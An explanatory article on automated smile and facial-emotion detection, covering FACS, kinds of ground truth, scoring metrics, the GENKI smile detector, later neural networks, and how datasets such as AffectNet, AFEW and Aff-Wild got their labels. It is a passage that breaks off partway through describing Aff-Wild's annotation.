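# Inferring emotion and mood from facial expressions in uncontrolled settings: smile detection, its datasets, its validity and its uses

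## What separates a smile, an emotion and a mood?

Smile detection is a task in computer vision, the branch of computing that extracts information from images. A smile detector is software that outputs whether a face in a photograph or video frame is smiling, or the probability that it is. Its numerical output is called the smile score, which users often read as the intensity of the smile. Much of the interest is in images taken "in the wild", meaning outside the laboratory with no control over lighting, pose, camera or behaviour, such as holiday photographs, webcam video and footage from a shop's ceiling camera.

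Many products and studies also treat the smile as a sign of happiness, satisfaction or good mood. Microsoft's Emotion API, for instance, promised to detect what a person was feeling from video of their face. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a long review of the research on faces and emotion, cites the API as one example of a widespread belief that emotions can be read from faces.

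Consider a shop cashier who smiles at a customer while a camera above the till records her. Someone watching the recording might make any of five claims:

1. The pixels show a face.
2. Her lip corners are raised.
3. An observer would call the face happy.
4. She feels happy now.
5. She is in a good mood today.

A person can smile without feeling happy, or feel happy without being in a good mood. A person can also feel happy and keep a straight face. Claims about smiles, emotions and moods therefore each need their own evidence.

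### The movement

Anyone can see whether a picture shows a face, but judging whether the lip corners are raised takes a more careful observer. The standard tool for this is the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978, building on the work of the Swedish anatomist Carl-Herman Hjortsjö. FACS breaks visible facial movement into action units (AUs), each corresponding to the contraction of one muscle or a small group of muscles.

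Two units matter most for smiles. In AU12, the zygomatic major muscle pulls the lip corners. In AU6, the outer part of the muscle that rings the eye raises the cheeks. Coders grade each unit from A (a trace) to E (the maximum), so a faint smile might be AU12A and a broad one AU12E. A smile that combines AU12 with AU6 is called a Duchenne smile. Researchers long took it as the mark of real enjoyment, but this is now disputed.

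Human coders train for many weeks. Barrett and colleagues' review reports that experts approach a reliability of .80 for individual units, so even their coding is somewhat uncertain. FACS only describes movement, so a coder who writes "AU12" for the cashier records what her face did, not why. Facial electromyography is more sensitive because electrodes on the skin detect muscle contractions too small to see, but it is impractical at a till. The same review found 123 studies that used it, none of them on natural facial movement in everyday life.

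### What an observer sees

Asking observers what emotion they see in a face produces a perceived-emotion label. Their answers depend partly on the options they are given, most often the six "basic" emotion categories: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Ekman argued that each has a facial expression common to all humans, and the usual tables list happiness as AU6 plus AU12. Other researchers reject that theory, but the six categories remain in use, and most automatic tools for analysing expressions try to recognise them (Kim, Bian and Krumhuber, 2025, *A Review of 25 Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expression Databases*).

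The alternative is to rate the face on two scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal runs from sleepy to alert. Excitement is pleasant with high arousal, and relaxation is pleasant with low arousal. Distress is the unpleasant counterpart of excitement, and sluggishness is the unpleasant counterpart of relaxation. The scales let a rater distinguish an excited smile from a contented one, whereas the word "happy" would cover both.

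One observer's label is not enough to identify an expression, because observers often disagree. For *Chehre* (2026), a dataset of videos in which people made faces in response to emoji, 1,242 participants at a North American university chose the label that best described each expression. Krippendorff's alpha for their first choices was 0.305, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement would probably be higher for a plain grin. Even so, the evidence is more accurately reported as a count of votes, such as "34 of 40 people chose happy", than as a single word.

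### What she feels, now and today

Affect is the general word for emotion, mood and feeling. An emotion is a short-lived state, such as anger or delight, and it is usually about something. A mood lasts longer and need not be about anything. In *Cognitive Reappraisal is More Effective for Regulating Emotions than Moods*, Meyers, Hu and Tamir (2025) contrast a driver who is irritated about being stuck in traffic with someone who just wakes up irritated.

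They regard this "aboutness" as the least contested difference between emotion and mood, and duration as more doubtful. But *Distinctions between emotion and mood*, by Beedie, Terry and Lane, reviewed 65 academic contributions and found that 62% of authors cited duration and 41% cited aboutness. Among 106 non-academics, the most common answer was cause.

*Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion* (Russell, 2003) describes mood and emotion as built from the same underlying state of feeling good or bad, energized or enervated. This state is a mood when the person doesn't connect it to a cause, and an emotional episode begins once they do. On this view, the cashier could have the same pleasant feeling all morning, and it would become an emotion when she attributed it to a customer's joke.

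Her own answer, given soon after the smile, is the most direct evidence that she feels happy now. It is imperfect, because people may lack insight into their feelings or the words for them, and a cashier whose manager will read the answers has a reason to say she is happy. Still, no instrument has replaced asking people how they feel. Barrett and colleagues found no bodily or neural measurement that reliably distinguishes one emotion category from another. In anger, for example, blood pressure can rise, fall or stay the same.

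The claim about the cashier's mood today needs more evidence, because one frame of video covers only an instant of her day. In a study of sadness, Meyers and colleagues sent 184 students phone surveys six times a day for ten days, asking how sad they had felt in the last two hours and whether they were sad about something in particular. They classed sadness about something in particular as an emotion and other sadness as a mood. The same method would support the claim that the cashier is in a good mood if she answered several prompts over the day, her answers were mostly pleasant, and no single event accounted for them.

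Inferring a feeling directly from raised lip corners is a reverse inference, from an effect back to its supposed cause. It depends on p(happiness | smile), the probability that a person is happy given that they are smiling. This differs from p(smile | happiness), the probability that a happy person smiles. If a cashier smiles at every customer, p(smile | happiness) is high, but p(happiness | smile) is just the share of customers she serves while happy.

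### Four kinds of ground truth

In machine learning, "ground truth" means the set of answers against which developers score a system. Research on faces uses four kinds: coded movement, observers' judgement, self-report and the situation a person was put in. In the last kind, an experimenter plays a funny film, for example, and labels every face in the audience "amused". A researcher could label the cashier the same way by sending in a customer with a compliment and marking the next ten seconds as "happy".

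Inferring emotion from the situation is convenient because nobody has to code expressions or answer questions. But it assumes that everyone reacts to a situation in the same way, which Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) call simply untrue in *Faking It Isn't Making It*. For example, a compliment from a stranger may please one cashier and annoy another.

Dawel and her co-authors also separate two questions that psychologists have often merged, which are how people interpret a facial expression and whether their interpretation matches what the person in the picture felt. Many "recognition accuracy" experiments used photographs of people posing expressions on instruction, without the matching emotion, so they measured agreement among viewers.

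How an expression came about therefore matters as much as who labelled it. A posed expression is made on request. An elicited expression is provoked by an experimenter, for example with a film or a bad smell. A spontaneous expression is neither requested nor provoked by an experimenter. Not everyone uses the terms this way. Kim and colleagues call film-provoked expressions "spontaneous" and reserve "in the wild" for unconstrained recordings. A spontaneous expression also need not be heartfelt. If the cashier smiles out of politeness, she may do so deliberately, even though no researcher asked for or provoked the smile.

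"In the wild" describes the recording conditions and does not rule out posing, since many photographs on the internet show people smiling for a camera. Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, checked samples from two large collections of web images and judged 46.5% of the AffectNet sample and 35.3% of the RAF-DB sample to be posed. Those percentages are rough, because the samples had equal numbers of images for each emotion label, unlike the full collections, and a smile counted as posed if AU6 was missing, which is a disputed test. Even so, a sizeable share of the "wild" faces were probably posed.

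### Scoring a detector

In an invented example, the camera above the till yields ten stills. A detector gives each still a smile score, a FACS coder notes whether AU12 is present, and the cashier says whether she felt happy when it was taken.

| Still | Smile score | Coder saw AU12 | Cashier felt happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.90 | yes | no |
| 3 | 0.80 | no | no |
| 4 | 0.70 | yes | yes |
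| 5 | 0.60 | no | yes |
| 6 | 0.40 | yes | no |
| 7 | 0.30 | no | no |
| 8 | 0.20 | no | yes |
| 9 | 0.10 | no | no |
| 10 | 0.05 | no | no |

If the coder's column is taken as ground truth and any score above 0.5 counts as a smile, the detector flags stills 1 to 5. Three of those are smiles and two are false alarms. The detector also misses the smile in still 6.

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, 7 of 10, or 70%. Precision is the share of flagged stills that really are smiles, 3 of 5, or 60%. Recall is the share of real smiles that the detector flagged, 3 of 4, or 75%. Moving the threshold can raise precision and lower recall, or the reverse. At 0.85, the detector flags only stills 1 and 2, so precision rises to 100% and recall falls to 50%.

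The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, doesn't depend on choosing a single threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes, and the area under it equals the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Four smiles and six non-smiles make 24 pairs, and the smile scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUC is 21/24, or 0.875. Guessing would give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

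Accuracy can make a system look better than it is when one answer is much more common than the other. Software that never reported a smile would be right on six of these ten stills, but its recall would be zero.

A better detector could reproduce the coder's column exactly. Its accuracy, precision and recall would all be 100% against coded movement. Scored against the cashier's own answers, the same output finds two of her four happy moments, misses the other two and raises two false alarms. Accuracy drops to 60%, no better than always answering "not happy", and precision and recall drop to 50%. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026), a paper on voices, recommends that researchers state which kind of label a score refers to, because a different label means a different quantity.

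Real systems show the same gap. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested models trained on observers' ratings of speech, using recorded monologues whose speakers had also rated themselves. They measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect match and near 0 for none. It penalises errors of scale and level as well as of shape. For arousal, the audio model scored 0.48 against observers' ratings and 0.03 against the speakers' own. For valence, the transcript models scored above 0.6 against observers' ratings and about 0.3 against the speakers' own.

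Even a model that reproduced the human observers' labels perfectly would not have closed that gap, because those labels agreed with the speakers' self-ratings at only −0.04 for arousal and 0.30 for valence. The timing of self-report also seems to matter. In a second collection, where actors rated themselves after watching their recordings, agreement was 0.56 for arousal and 0.78 for valence. These results come from voices and words, and may not hold for faces.

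*Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment in which 32 people rode in a simulated self-driving car. They turned a knob to report their comfort from moment to moment. In the harshest run, the car cornered and braked hard as a pedestrian crossed, and reported comfort dropped sharply. Software classified the faces of 24 participants, 15 of whom stayed neutral throughout. Of the nine who reacted, eight showed a "happy" expression and four showed surprise. Fear was never dominant.

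The researchers informally compared the output with the video and found that the software had described the visible expressions correctly. It had still missed the participants' discomfort. However, participants used the knob to report comfort, not happiness, and many said they had enjoyed the ride, so some of the smiles may have accompanied real amusement. The software could have detected that amusement correctly and still been no use for measuring perceived risk, which was the researchers' aim.

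## How were smile detectors made to work outside the laboratory?

In 2006, a research group at the University of California, San Diego, reported on a system that recognised expressions in laboratory photographs better than any other the group knew of. Its AUC for detecting smiles was close to 98% on laboratory photographs but fell to 85% on ordinary photographs from the web. Given one smiling and one non-smiling face, the system ranked the pair wrongly about once in 50 tries on the laboratory photographs and about once in 7 on the web photographs.

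Whitehill, Littlewort and colleagues (2009), in *Towards Practical Smile Detection*, blamed the photographs used for training and testing. The most popular set, Cohn-Kanade, shows about a hundred people posing expressions under controlled lighting. To show how easy this set was, they shrank each face to 8×8 pixels and fitted a simple linear regression to the 64 brightness values. This crude detector scored 97% on the laboratory faces and 72% on faces from the web. A high score on the laboratory faces is therefore weak evidence that a detector is good.

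The group built a detector for a "smile shutter", a camera function that takes the picture when people smile, and limited the task to faces turned no more than about 20 degrees away from the lens. They report that it became the basis of the first smile detector in a commercial digital camera.

### A training set from the web

Researchers began by collecting photographs like those a smile-detecting camera would have to handle. The GENKI dataset contains 63,000 images from personal web pages, showing almost as many different people, indoors and outdoors. Ordinary people took the pictures for their own purposes, with whatever camera and light they had.

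Annotators looked for a "prototypical smile" in each face and labelled it "happy" (45% of images), "not happy" (26%) or "unclear" (29%). The label "happy" meant only that a smile was visible. An earlier draft of the paper, *Developing a Practical Smile Detector*, explains that a prototypical smile needs only the muscle behind AU12.

The researchers left the "unclear" images, nearly three in ten, out of both training and testing, so every result below describes only faces that the annotators could classify. A camera's smile shutter must also decide whether to fire on the unclear ones. *Smile detection in the wild based on transfer learning* (Guo, Polanía and Barner, 2018) repeats a report that early smile shutters from Sony and Samsung caught big smiles but missed slight ones.

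The group also kept only the faces that its detector, designed for roughly frontal views, had found. That left 17,822 smiles and 7,782 non-smiles, a total of 25,604 images, or about 41% of the collection.

### From photograph to smile score

The detector worked in five steps:

1. Software finds the face, and then the centres of the eyes.
2. It converts the image to grey, then rotates, crops and scales it so that the eyes always fall on the same two spots. This leaves a tiny picture, 24 pixels by 24.
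3. A bank of filters turns those 576 pixels into a long list of numbers that describe local patterns of light and dark.
4. A classifier combines the numbers into one, the smile score.
5. If the score exceeds a threshold, the image counts as a smile.

*Automatic Facial Expression Recognition* (Whitehill, Bartlett and Movellan, 2014) describes much the same sequence of stages that nearly all expression recognisers of the time followed. Developers can replace one stage without rebuilding the rest, although retraining the later stages often helps because they will have adapted to the errors of the earlier ones.

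The 2009 experiments compared several kinds of filter. A box filter adds up the brightness in one rectangle and subtracts the brightness in neighbouring rectangles, so a filter over the mouth might give a large value when a bright row of teeth lies between darker lips. Computers can calculate these sums very quickly. A Gabor energy filter responds to stripes of a certain width and direction. The researchers used eight directions and five widths at each of the 576 pixels, which gave 23,040 numbers per face, compared with 322,945 from the box filters. A third type, the edge orientation histogram, summarises the directions of the edges within a patch.

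They also compared two classifiers. GentleBoost builds its answer in rounds. In each round it searches the whole bank for the one filter that, after passing through a suitable curve, most reduces the error still remaining. After 500 rounds it has 500 small contributions, and the smile score is their sum:

score(x) = h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₅₀₀(x) ≈ log [ p(smile | x) / p(no smile | x) ]

Here x is the image and each h is one filter with its curve. A score of zero means a smile and a non-smile are equally likely, and a higher score means a smile is more likely. The alternative, a linear support vector machine (SVM), uses all the filters at once. It treats each face as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, finds the flat boundary that best separates smiles from non-smiles, and scores a new face by which side of the boundary it is on and how far away it is.

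### Which choices mattered

In the most important comparison, Whitehill and colleagues kept the training set the same size and changed only the source of its images. Cohn-Kanade supplied 949 usable frames, so they drew 949 images at random from GENKI, trained one detector on each set, and tested both detectors on faces from both datasets. The table gives the AUC in percent.

| Trained on | Tested on web faces (GENKI) | Tested on laboratory faces (Cohn-Kanade) |
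|---|---|---|
| 949 web images | 95.1 | 98.4 |
| 949 laboratory images | 84.9 | 100 |

Detectors trained on web images scored 98.4 on laboratory images, compared with 100 for those trained on laboratory images, a difference small enough to be chance. On web images, however, the laboratory-trained detectors scored about ten points lower than the web-trained ones. The researchers concluded that a web collection may be the better training set for smiles. A measurement in the draft helps explain why. After they had standardised the faces, the average pixel varied considerably more across the web images in GENKI (0.67) than across the laboratory images in Cohn-Kanade (0.40).

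The comparison was not quite even, though, because only 101 of the 949 laboratory frames showed a smile, whereas a random draw of the same size from GENKI would contain about 660. Some of GENKI's advantage may therefore have come from training on more smiles rather than on more varied light and faces.

With GentleBoost, detectors using box filters or edge histograms improved little after about 2,000 training images, while those using Gabor filters were still improving at 20,000. The researchers' rule of thumb was 1,000 to 10,000 images for each expression a system should recognise. Despite GENKI's size, a small pilot test found lower accuracy on Black faces than on white ones.

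Alignment also mattered. The automatic eye-finder missed the true position by about 8% of the distance between the eyes, twice the typical disagreement between human coders. When the training set was small, replacing hand-marked eyes with automatic ones lowered AUC by more than five points. With large training sets the drop was under two points, and the best results were 98.0% with hand-marked eyes and 96.4% with automatic ones. The same group had earlier reported, mistakenly, that precise alignment was not worth the trouble, because they had relied on laboratory faces that were too easy to reveal the problem.

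The most surprising result concerned filters and classifiers. These are the AUCs for 20,000 training images and automatically located eyes:

| Filters | Linear SVM | GentleBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Gabor energy | 96.3 | 91.4 |
| Box | 91.6 | 96.1 |

Gabor filters outperformed box filters with a linear SVM, but box filters did better with GentleBoost. Whitehill and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that box filters and a linear SVM can together compute only linear functions of the pixels, because a box filter sums pixels and the SVM adds up those sums. Gabor energy filters square their outputs and GentleBoost applies nonlinear functions to its inputs, and either step allows more complicated rules. To test this explanation, the researchers paired the box filters with a nonlinear SVM, and the AUC rose from 91.6% to 94.6%. The second is that boosting works best when it can choose from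 a large, redundant set of features, and there were 14 times as many box filters as Gabor filters.

This work did not show how well a detector would handle people who talk and move. The 2014 review reports that a system trained to detect action units on posed faces scored 98% for AU12 on posed expressions but 86% on people being interviewed about their opinions, some of whom were lying. Spontaneous movements are usually weaker and blend with speech, and people turn their heads during conversation. GENKI solved the problem of varied lighting and cameras, but it consists of still photographs, many of them probably posed.

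### Does a higher score mean a bigger smile?

The annotators of GENKI recorded only whether a smile was present, not how broad it was. Whitehill and colleagues ran two tests of whether the detector's score still matched how strong a smile looks to people.

For the first, the researchers printed 48 GENKI faces on cards. Five people each sorted the cards, eight at a time, from the weakest smile to the strongest. The average correlation between a person's order and the detector's scores was 0.894. The correlation was 0.923 between two people's orders, and 0.969 when one person sorted the same cards again. So the detector agreed with people nearly as well as they agreed with each other. But the researchers had used the detector's own scores to pick cards covering a range of smile strengths, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to reach.

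The other test used five laboratory videos, between 11 and 57 seconds long, of someone watching comedy clips. Four people rated the smile continuously as each video played. The correlation between human and machine was 0.836, compared with 0.939 between humans. The researchers had first smoothed the detector's output over a window of 5.7 seconds and shifted it by 1.8 seconds, choosing both values to suit the human ratings. A one-second smile would barely show after so much smoothing, so the result is evidence only about how well the detector follows slow changes in smiling.

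Both tests compared the score with how strong a smile looked to an observer. Neither used the A-to-E grades of FACS or a self-report of amusement from the person watching the comedy. A correlation also doesn't show whether the scores are at the right level, since a detector could rank every smile correctly and still rate them all too high.

Girard, Cohn and De la Torre (2015), in *Estimating smile intensity*, call it "flawed in practice as well as in theory" to train an SVM on yes-or-no labels and treat the distance from its boundary as intensity. Such a classifier learns only whether a face is smiling. Suppose the cashier gives two customers the same grin, once in good light and once with her face half in shadow. Her score may drop from 0.95 to 0.70 in the shadow because the same smile is harder to detect. Similarly, a faint smile in a sharp picture could outscore a broad one in a blurred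 picture.

Detectors can estimate smile intensity better if they are trained on smiles that coders have graded for strength. *Automatic Detection and Intensity Estimation of Spontaneous Smiles* (Girard, 2014) compared models trained on graded labels with models trained on yes-or-no labels, using two large databases of spontaneous expressions. The models trained on graded labels estimated intensity better, and one type was also better at detecting whether a smile was present. These findings don't contradict the card test, which used GentleBoost rather than an SVM and showed only that a yes-or-no score can follow intensity to some degree.

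Because those labels are expensive, researchers still use a classifier's output as a measure of smile intensity. *Dynamics of facial actions for assessing smile genuineness* acknowledges the criticism but uses SVM distance anyway, because graded labels are hard to obtain and prone to error. It uses the distance to find when a smile begins, peaks and fades, and a rough curve may be enough for that. The practice is harder to defend when the number itself is the result. *Association of intensity and dominance of CEOs' smiles with corporate performance* took its "smile intensity" from a program called FACET, whose output is the base-10 logarithm of the odds that an expert coder would call the face joyful. An intensity of 1 means odds of ten to one, and an intensity of 2 means a hundred to one. A higher score therefore means that the label is more certain, and a doubled score doesn't mean that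 the smile is twice as broad or the executive twice as happy.

### What neural networks changed

Most later work used GENKI-4K, a small public part of GENKI released by MPLab, the San Diego laboratory behind the collection. Its 4,000 images are labelled for smiling and head angle. It has 2,162 smiling faces and 1,838 non-smiling ones, with no "unclear" category. Researchers usually split the images into four parts, train on three and test on the fourth, repeating this until each part has been tested. They report the percentage of correct answers, which would be 54% for a detector that always answered "smiling". These percentages can't be compared directly with the AUCs above.

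Hand-designed filters improved over the next few years. In 2012, a method that compared the brightness of pairs of pixels reached 89.7% accuracy. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *A new descriptor of gradients Self-Similarity for smile detection in unconstrained scenarios*, reached 94.6% by combining raw pixels with two descriptions of how edges run across the face. They also noticed that aligning faces by the eyes alone left mouths in different places and sometimes cut them off. Aligning the mouth as well raised a simple raw-pixel detector's accuracy from 85.7% to 89.2%. But they marked the eyes and mouths by hand, so their figures don't include the errors an automatic landmark finder would make.

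A convolutional neural network learns its filters from examples, so nobody has to design them. Early layers respond to edges and outlines, and later layers combine these into larger patterns. Such networks usually need far more than GENKI-4K's 4,000 images, so Guo and colleagues used transfer learning, the reuse of a network trained for another task. They started with VGG-Face, which had learned to recognise some 2,600 celebrities and public figures from 2.6 million photographs. They froze its convolutional layers, replaced its final layer with a two-output layer for smile and non-smile, and trained the last three layers on GENKI-4K. Training took 30 minutes, and accuracy reached 95.4%.

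The reused layers evidently still carried enough information about the mouth and cheeks to detect smiles, even though a network that recognises people ought to ignore whether they are smiling. The network was also less sensitive to changes in its input. Without alignment, accuracy fell only from 95.4% to 94.8%, and without colour to 94.9%. When the researchers added noise or blur, accuracy stayed above 80% even at the strongest setting.

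*SmileNet* (Jang, Gunes and Patras, 2017) removed the separate preparation steps. Its network takes a whole colour photograph and outputs six numbers for each point on a set of grids, from fine to coarse: the probability that a face is there, four numbers for the position and size of a box around it, and the probability that the face is smiling. The software keeps points where the face probability exceeds 0.5, merges overlapping boxes, and gives the smile probability for each remaining box. The researchers trained the face-finding part first, copied much of what it had learned into the smile part, and then trained the smile part on CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs. SmileNet handled about 21 images per second on a laptop's graphics chip, including pictures with several faces.

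Trained only on CelebA, SmileNet classified 95.2% of GENKI-4K correctly. The San Diego group's 2006 system had failed this kind of test, in which the training and test faces come from different collections. Further training on GENKI-4K raised SmileNet's accuracy to 95.8%. The researchers counted any face the network failed to detect as "non-smile", which was scored as correct if the person was not smiling and as an error if they were.

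| Method | Filters | Preparation of the face | Accuracy on GENKI-4K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel comparisons (2012) | designed | eyes marked by hand | 89.7% |
| Gao and colleagues | designed | eyes and mouth marked by hand | 94.6% |
| Guo and colleagues | learned, from face recognition | automatic detection and alignment | 95.4% |
| Jang and colleagues | learned | none | 95.8% |

SmileNet classified about 46 more photographs in 4,000 correctly than the best designed filters, so neural networks improved accuracy on this benchmark only slightly. Their larger contribution was to reach the same level without anyone marking eyes and mouths. That depended on large training collections as well as the type of model. Jang and colleagues cite a smaller network, trained from scratch on GENKI-4K, that scored 92.1% on aligned faces but 78.1% on photographs in which nobody had located the face.

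### How current detectors perform

Accuracy on CelebA has risen by only about one percentage point in a decade. SmileNet and two rival networks scored between 92% and 93% from 2015 to 2017. *CASL* (2026), a study of how image generators work, trained two ordinary classifiers as measuring tools, and they scored 93.3% and 93.6% on the label "Smiling". The comparison is rough because the tests used different splits of the data. Part of the remaining error may lie in the labels, since a half-smile has no correct yes-or-no label. A small model for phones, described in *Smartphone monitoring of smiling as a behavioral proxy of well-being* (2025), reached 90.8% on its developers' own test images.

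Research has largely moved on from simply detecting smiles. Some of it, such as *HadaSmileNet* (2025), tries to separate genuine smiles from posed ones. General toolkits report action units, of which AU12 is only one. *OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source toolkit that follows similar steps to the San Diego group's detector. It finds the face, aligns it, extracts features and classifies them. The features come partly from a network first trained for face recognition, as in Guo and colleagues' detector.

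These toolkits score lower, but on a harder task. The usual measure is F1, a kind of average of precision and recall that is high only when both are high. OpenFace 3.0 reaches an F1 of 60% on one standard set of FACS-coded videos and 62% on another, BP4D, where its predecessor scored 53%. *Facial-R1* (2025), which adapts a model that handles both images and text, averages 67.4% over 12 action units on BP4D. These averages don't show how well a system detects AU12, because they combine smiles with subtle movements such as a tightening of the lips.

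A smile detector's measured accuracy can depend more on how strict the test is than on which detector is used. *Identification of smile events using automated facial expression recognition* (Dotzer, Kachel and colleagues, 2025) tested the smile measure in Apple's face-tracking software on videos of nine children at an autism clinic. The software detected 27 of 28 smiles and gave 2 false alarms in 51 clips without a smile. But one of the researchers had picked clips with clear expressions and unobstructed faces, and the same children appeared in the clips used to set the threshold.

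Dotzer and colleagues contrast this with *Automated detection of smiles as discrete episodes*, a 2022 study of spontaneous smiles in 30 people. Its software had to find whole smiles and achieved an AUC of 0.94. It detected 89.7% of smiles and correctly rejected 82.9% of non-smiles. Most of its errors involved yawns or something covering the mouth.

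## Where do the training faces and their emotion labels come from?

GENKI's labels recorded only whether a face was smiling. Training a system to recognise anger or fear, or to rate how pleasant someone's emotional state is, requires faces with emotion labels. Researchers have collected these faces in four main ways: searching the web for emotion words, cutting clips from films, downloading videos of people reacting to something, and recording volunteers through their own webcams. The method affects which faces enter a collection and what a label such as "happy" means.

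### Searching the web for emotion words

AffectNet, a collection of about a million web photographs, is one of the most popular sources of training faces. To build it, Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor (2017) combined emotion words with words for gender, age or ethnicity to make search phrases such as "joyful girl", "furious young lady" and "astonished senior". Direct translations worked badly, so native speakers wrote their own lists in Spanish, Portuguese, German, Arabic and Farsi. The team sent 1,250 phrases to Google, Bing and Yahoo, filtered out popular stock-photo sites, where people pose unnaturally, and kept the images in which software found a face.

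Twelve annotators at the University of Denver then labelled about 450,000 of the images. They assigned each one to one of 11 categories: neutral, the six basic emotions, contempt, "none", "uncertain" and "no face". They also rated valence and arousal, each from −1 to +1, by clicking a point in a circle. The ratings were not independent of the category. If an annotator chose "happy", the software showed a warning when the valence was not above zero or the arousal was outside the range −0.2 to 0.5. Annotators could override the warning if they were confident.

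The search phrases themselves turned out to be poor labels:

| Emotion in the search phrase | Annotators chose that emotion | Annotators chose "happy" |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 48.9% | 48.9% |
| Surprise | 16.0% | 30.4% |
| Sadness | 15.7% | 27.2% |
| Anger | 12.2% | 29.5% |
| Fear | 4.0% | 28.6% |
| Disgust | 2.7% | 33.0% |
| Contempt | 2.4% | 30.1% |

A search for fear returned about seven happy faces for every fearful one. Mollahosseini and colleagues think this is because people prefer to publish pictures of themselves looking happy.

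FER2013, an older collection made for a machine-learning competition, relied more heavily on search words. Its makers ran 184 emotion-related keywords through Google's image search, and human labellers then removed the images that didn't fit. That left 35,887 greyscale images, each 48 pixels square. RAF-DB also came from the web, but 40 trained annotators labelled its roughly 30,000 images, according to *Enhancing Facial Expression Recognition in Head-Mounted Displays with Synthetic Data* (2026). With so many votes, its makers could combine the two most common answers into a compound label such as "happily surprised".

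### When annotators disagree

Most AffectNet images have a label from only one annotator. To measure agreement, the team had a second annotator label 36,000 images without seeing the first label or the search phrase used to find the image. The two chose the same category for 60.7% of the images. They agreed most often on happy faces. When one annotator chose "happy", the other did too 79.6% of the time, compared with 61.1% for fear and 50.8% for neutral. Annotators most often confused fear with surprise.

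The researchers calculated the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between two ratings. It was 0.34 for valence and 0.36 for arousal, on scales two units long. The annotators disagreed on whether the valence was positive or negative in almost one in five images.

This disagreement limits how well any model can score against a single annotator. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators would call a face happy and the other 30 would call it neutral. Two annotators picked at random agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, while a model that labels the face "happy" agrees with a random annotator 70% of the time. The model therefore outscores a typical person without detecting anything that people miss, but it can't exceed 70% on faces like this unless it learns the habits of individual annotators. The ceiling for models is therefore somewhere above 60.7%.

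The same reasoning applies to the valence ratings. If both annotators' ratings scatter equally and independently around a shared value, each annotator has an RMSE of 0.34/√2, or about 0.24, from that value. A model that returned the shared value exactly would therefore have an RMSE of 0.24 against one annotator. A model with an RMSE of 0.30 against one annotator would have an RMSE of about 0.18 from the shared value, because √(0.30² − 0.24²) = 0.18.

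Kim and Wallraven (2021), in *Label quality in AffectNet*, put the best accuracy of models on AffectNet at about 61%. This looks similar to human accuracy, but the two aren't directly comparable because the models' figure covers eight categories with equal numbers of images, while the annotators chose among 11 categories, some much more common than others.

Some of AffectNet's test labels depend partly on the search phrase that found the photograph. When the two annotators disagreed and one of them had picked the emotion in the search phrase, the team used that answer. This settled 29.5% of the disagreements, or about 12% of the test images, and the team settled the rest at random.

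### Relabelling the same pictures

Kim and Wallraven asked 13 people to relabel 800 AffectNet images, 100 from each of eight categories. Of the 10,400 votes, 83% disagreed with the original label. A trained annotator had picked these images for being confusing, so the share of bad labels in AffectNet as a whole must be much lower. The new votes shifted strongly towards neutral and happy, and many faces originally labelled "contempt" were relabelled as happy. The 13 people agreed far better on valence, or how pleasant the expression was (an average correlation of 0.87), than on category (0.55) or arousal (0.47), so valence seems easier to judge than category in ambiguous stills.

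FER2013 shows how much labels can affect a model's score. Other researchers created FER+ by having a crowd relabel FER2013's pictures. Kim and Wallraven cite an accuracy of 70.2% on the old labels and 89.8% on the new ones. The models may also have differed, so better labels may not explain the whole gain.

An alternative to giving each face a single category is a "soft label", which might score a face 0.7 for happy and 0.3 for neutral. Fard, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *AffectNet+*, added soft labels to AffectNet using classifiers rather than more annotators, so a score of 0.7 is a model's estimate, not a share of annotators' votes. They trained the classifiers on images that at least two people had labelled.

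They also sorted the images by difficulty. An image was "easy" if the highest-scoring emotion matched the original human label, which was true of 86% of happy faces but only 13% of contemptuous ones. A standard network scored 86% on the easy images and 34% on the hardest group. Part of that gap comes from the sorting method itself, since classifiers had decided which images were easy.

### Cutting clips from films

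Films offer moving faces, varied settings and a wide range of emotions. Dhall, Goecke and colleagues (2012), in *Collecting Large, Richly Annotated Facial-Expression Databases from Movies*, used software that searched subtitles for emotion keywords and suggested scenes, which human annotators then checked. The resulting collection, Acted Facial Expressions in the Wild (AFEW), started with 54 films and shows more than 330 people aged from 1 to 77. A later version has 1,809 short clips, a few of them from reality television. Three annotators labelled each clip with one of the six basic emotions or "neutral".

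AFEW-VA adds frame-by-frame ratings of valence and arousal, from −10 to +10, for 600 of these film clips. According to Nagendra and Panigrahi (2024) in *Emotion Recognition from the perspective of Activity Recognition*, two certified FACS coders annotated the clips together and discussed every disagreement. Nagendra and Panigrahi call the result highly accurate. But joint annotation leaves no record of how far apart the coders were, so nobody can calculate agreement figures like those for AffectNet.

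AFEW is "in the wild" in its lighting, backgrounds and head movements, but its clips come from films, so the behaviour in them is also acted. According to Khan and Stinson, AFEW's makers defended skilled actors as an acceptable compromise because so little real-life footage existed. Khan and Stinson object that actors exaggerate so that an audience will understand them, and that films contain gender and racial stereotypes. Actors may also leave out things people really do, such as smiling when frustrated.

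### Downloading reaction videos

For the Aff-Wild dataset, Kollias, Tzirakis and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Affect Prediction in-the-wild*, looked for people who were not acting. They searched YouTube mainly for the word "reaction" and chose 298 videos of 200 people, more than 30 hours in total. The people watch a plot twist, taste something disgusting, ride a roller coaster or discover that they have been pranked. Many of these reactions are probably spontaneous, though people who film their own reactions for YouTube know they will have an audience.

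Eight people produced the labels:

1. Six annotators watched each video through, so that they knew what to expect.
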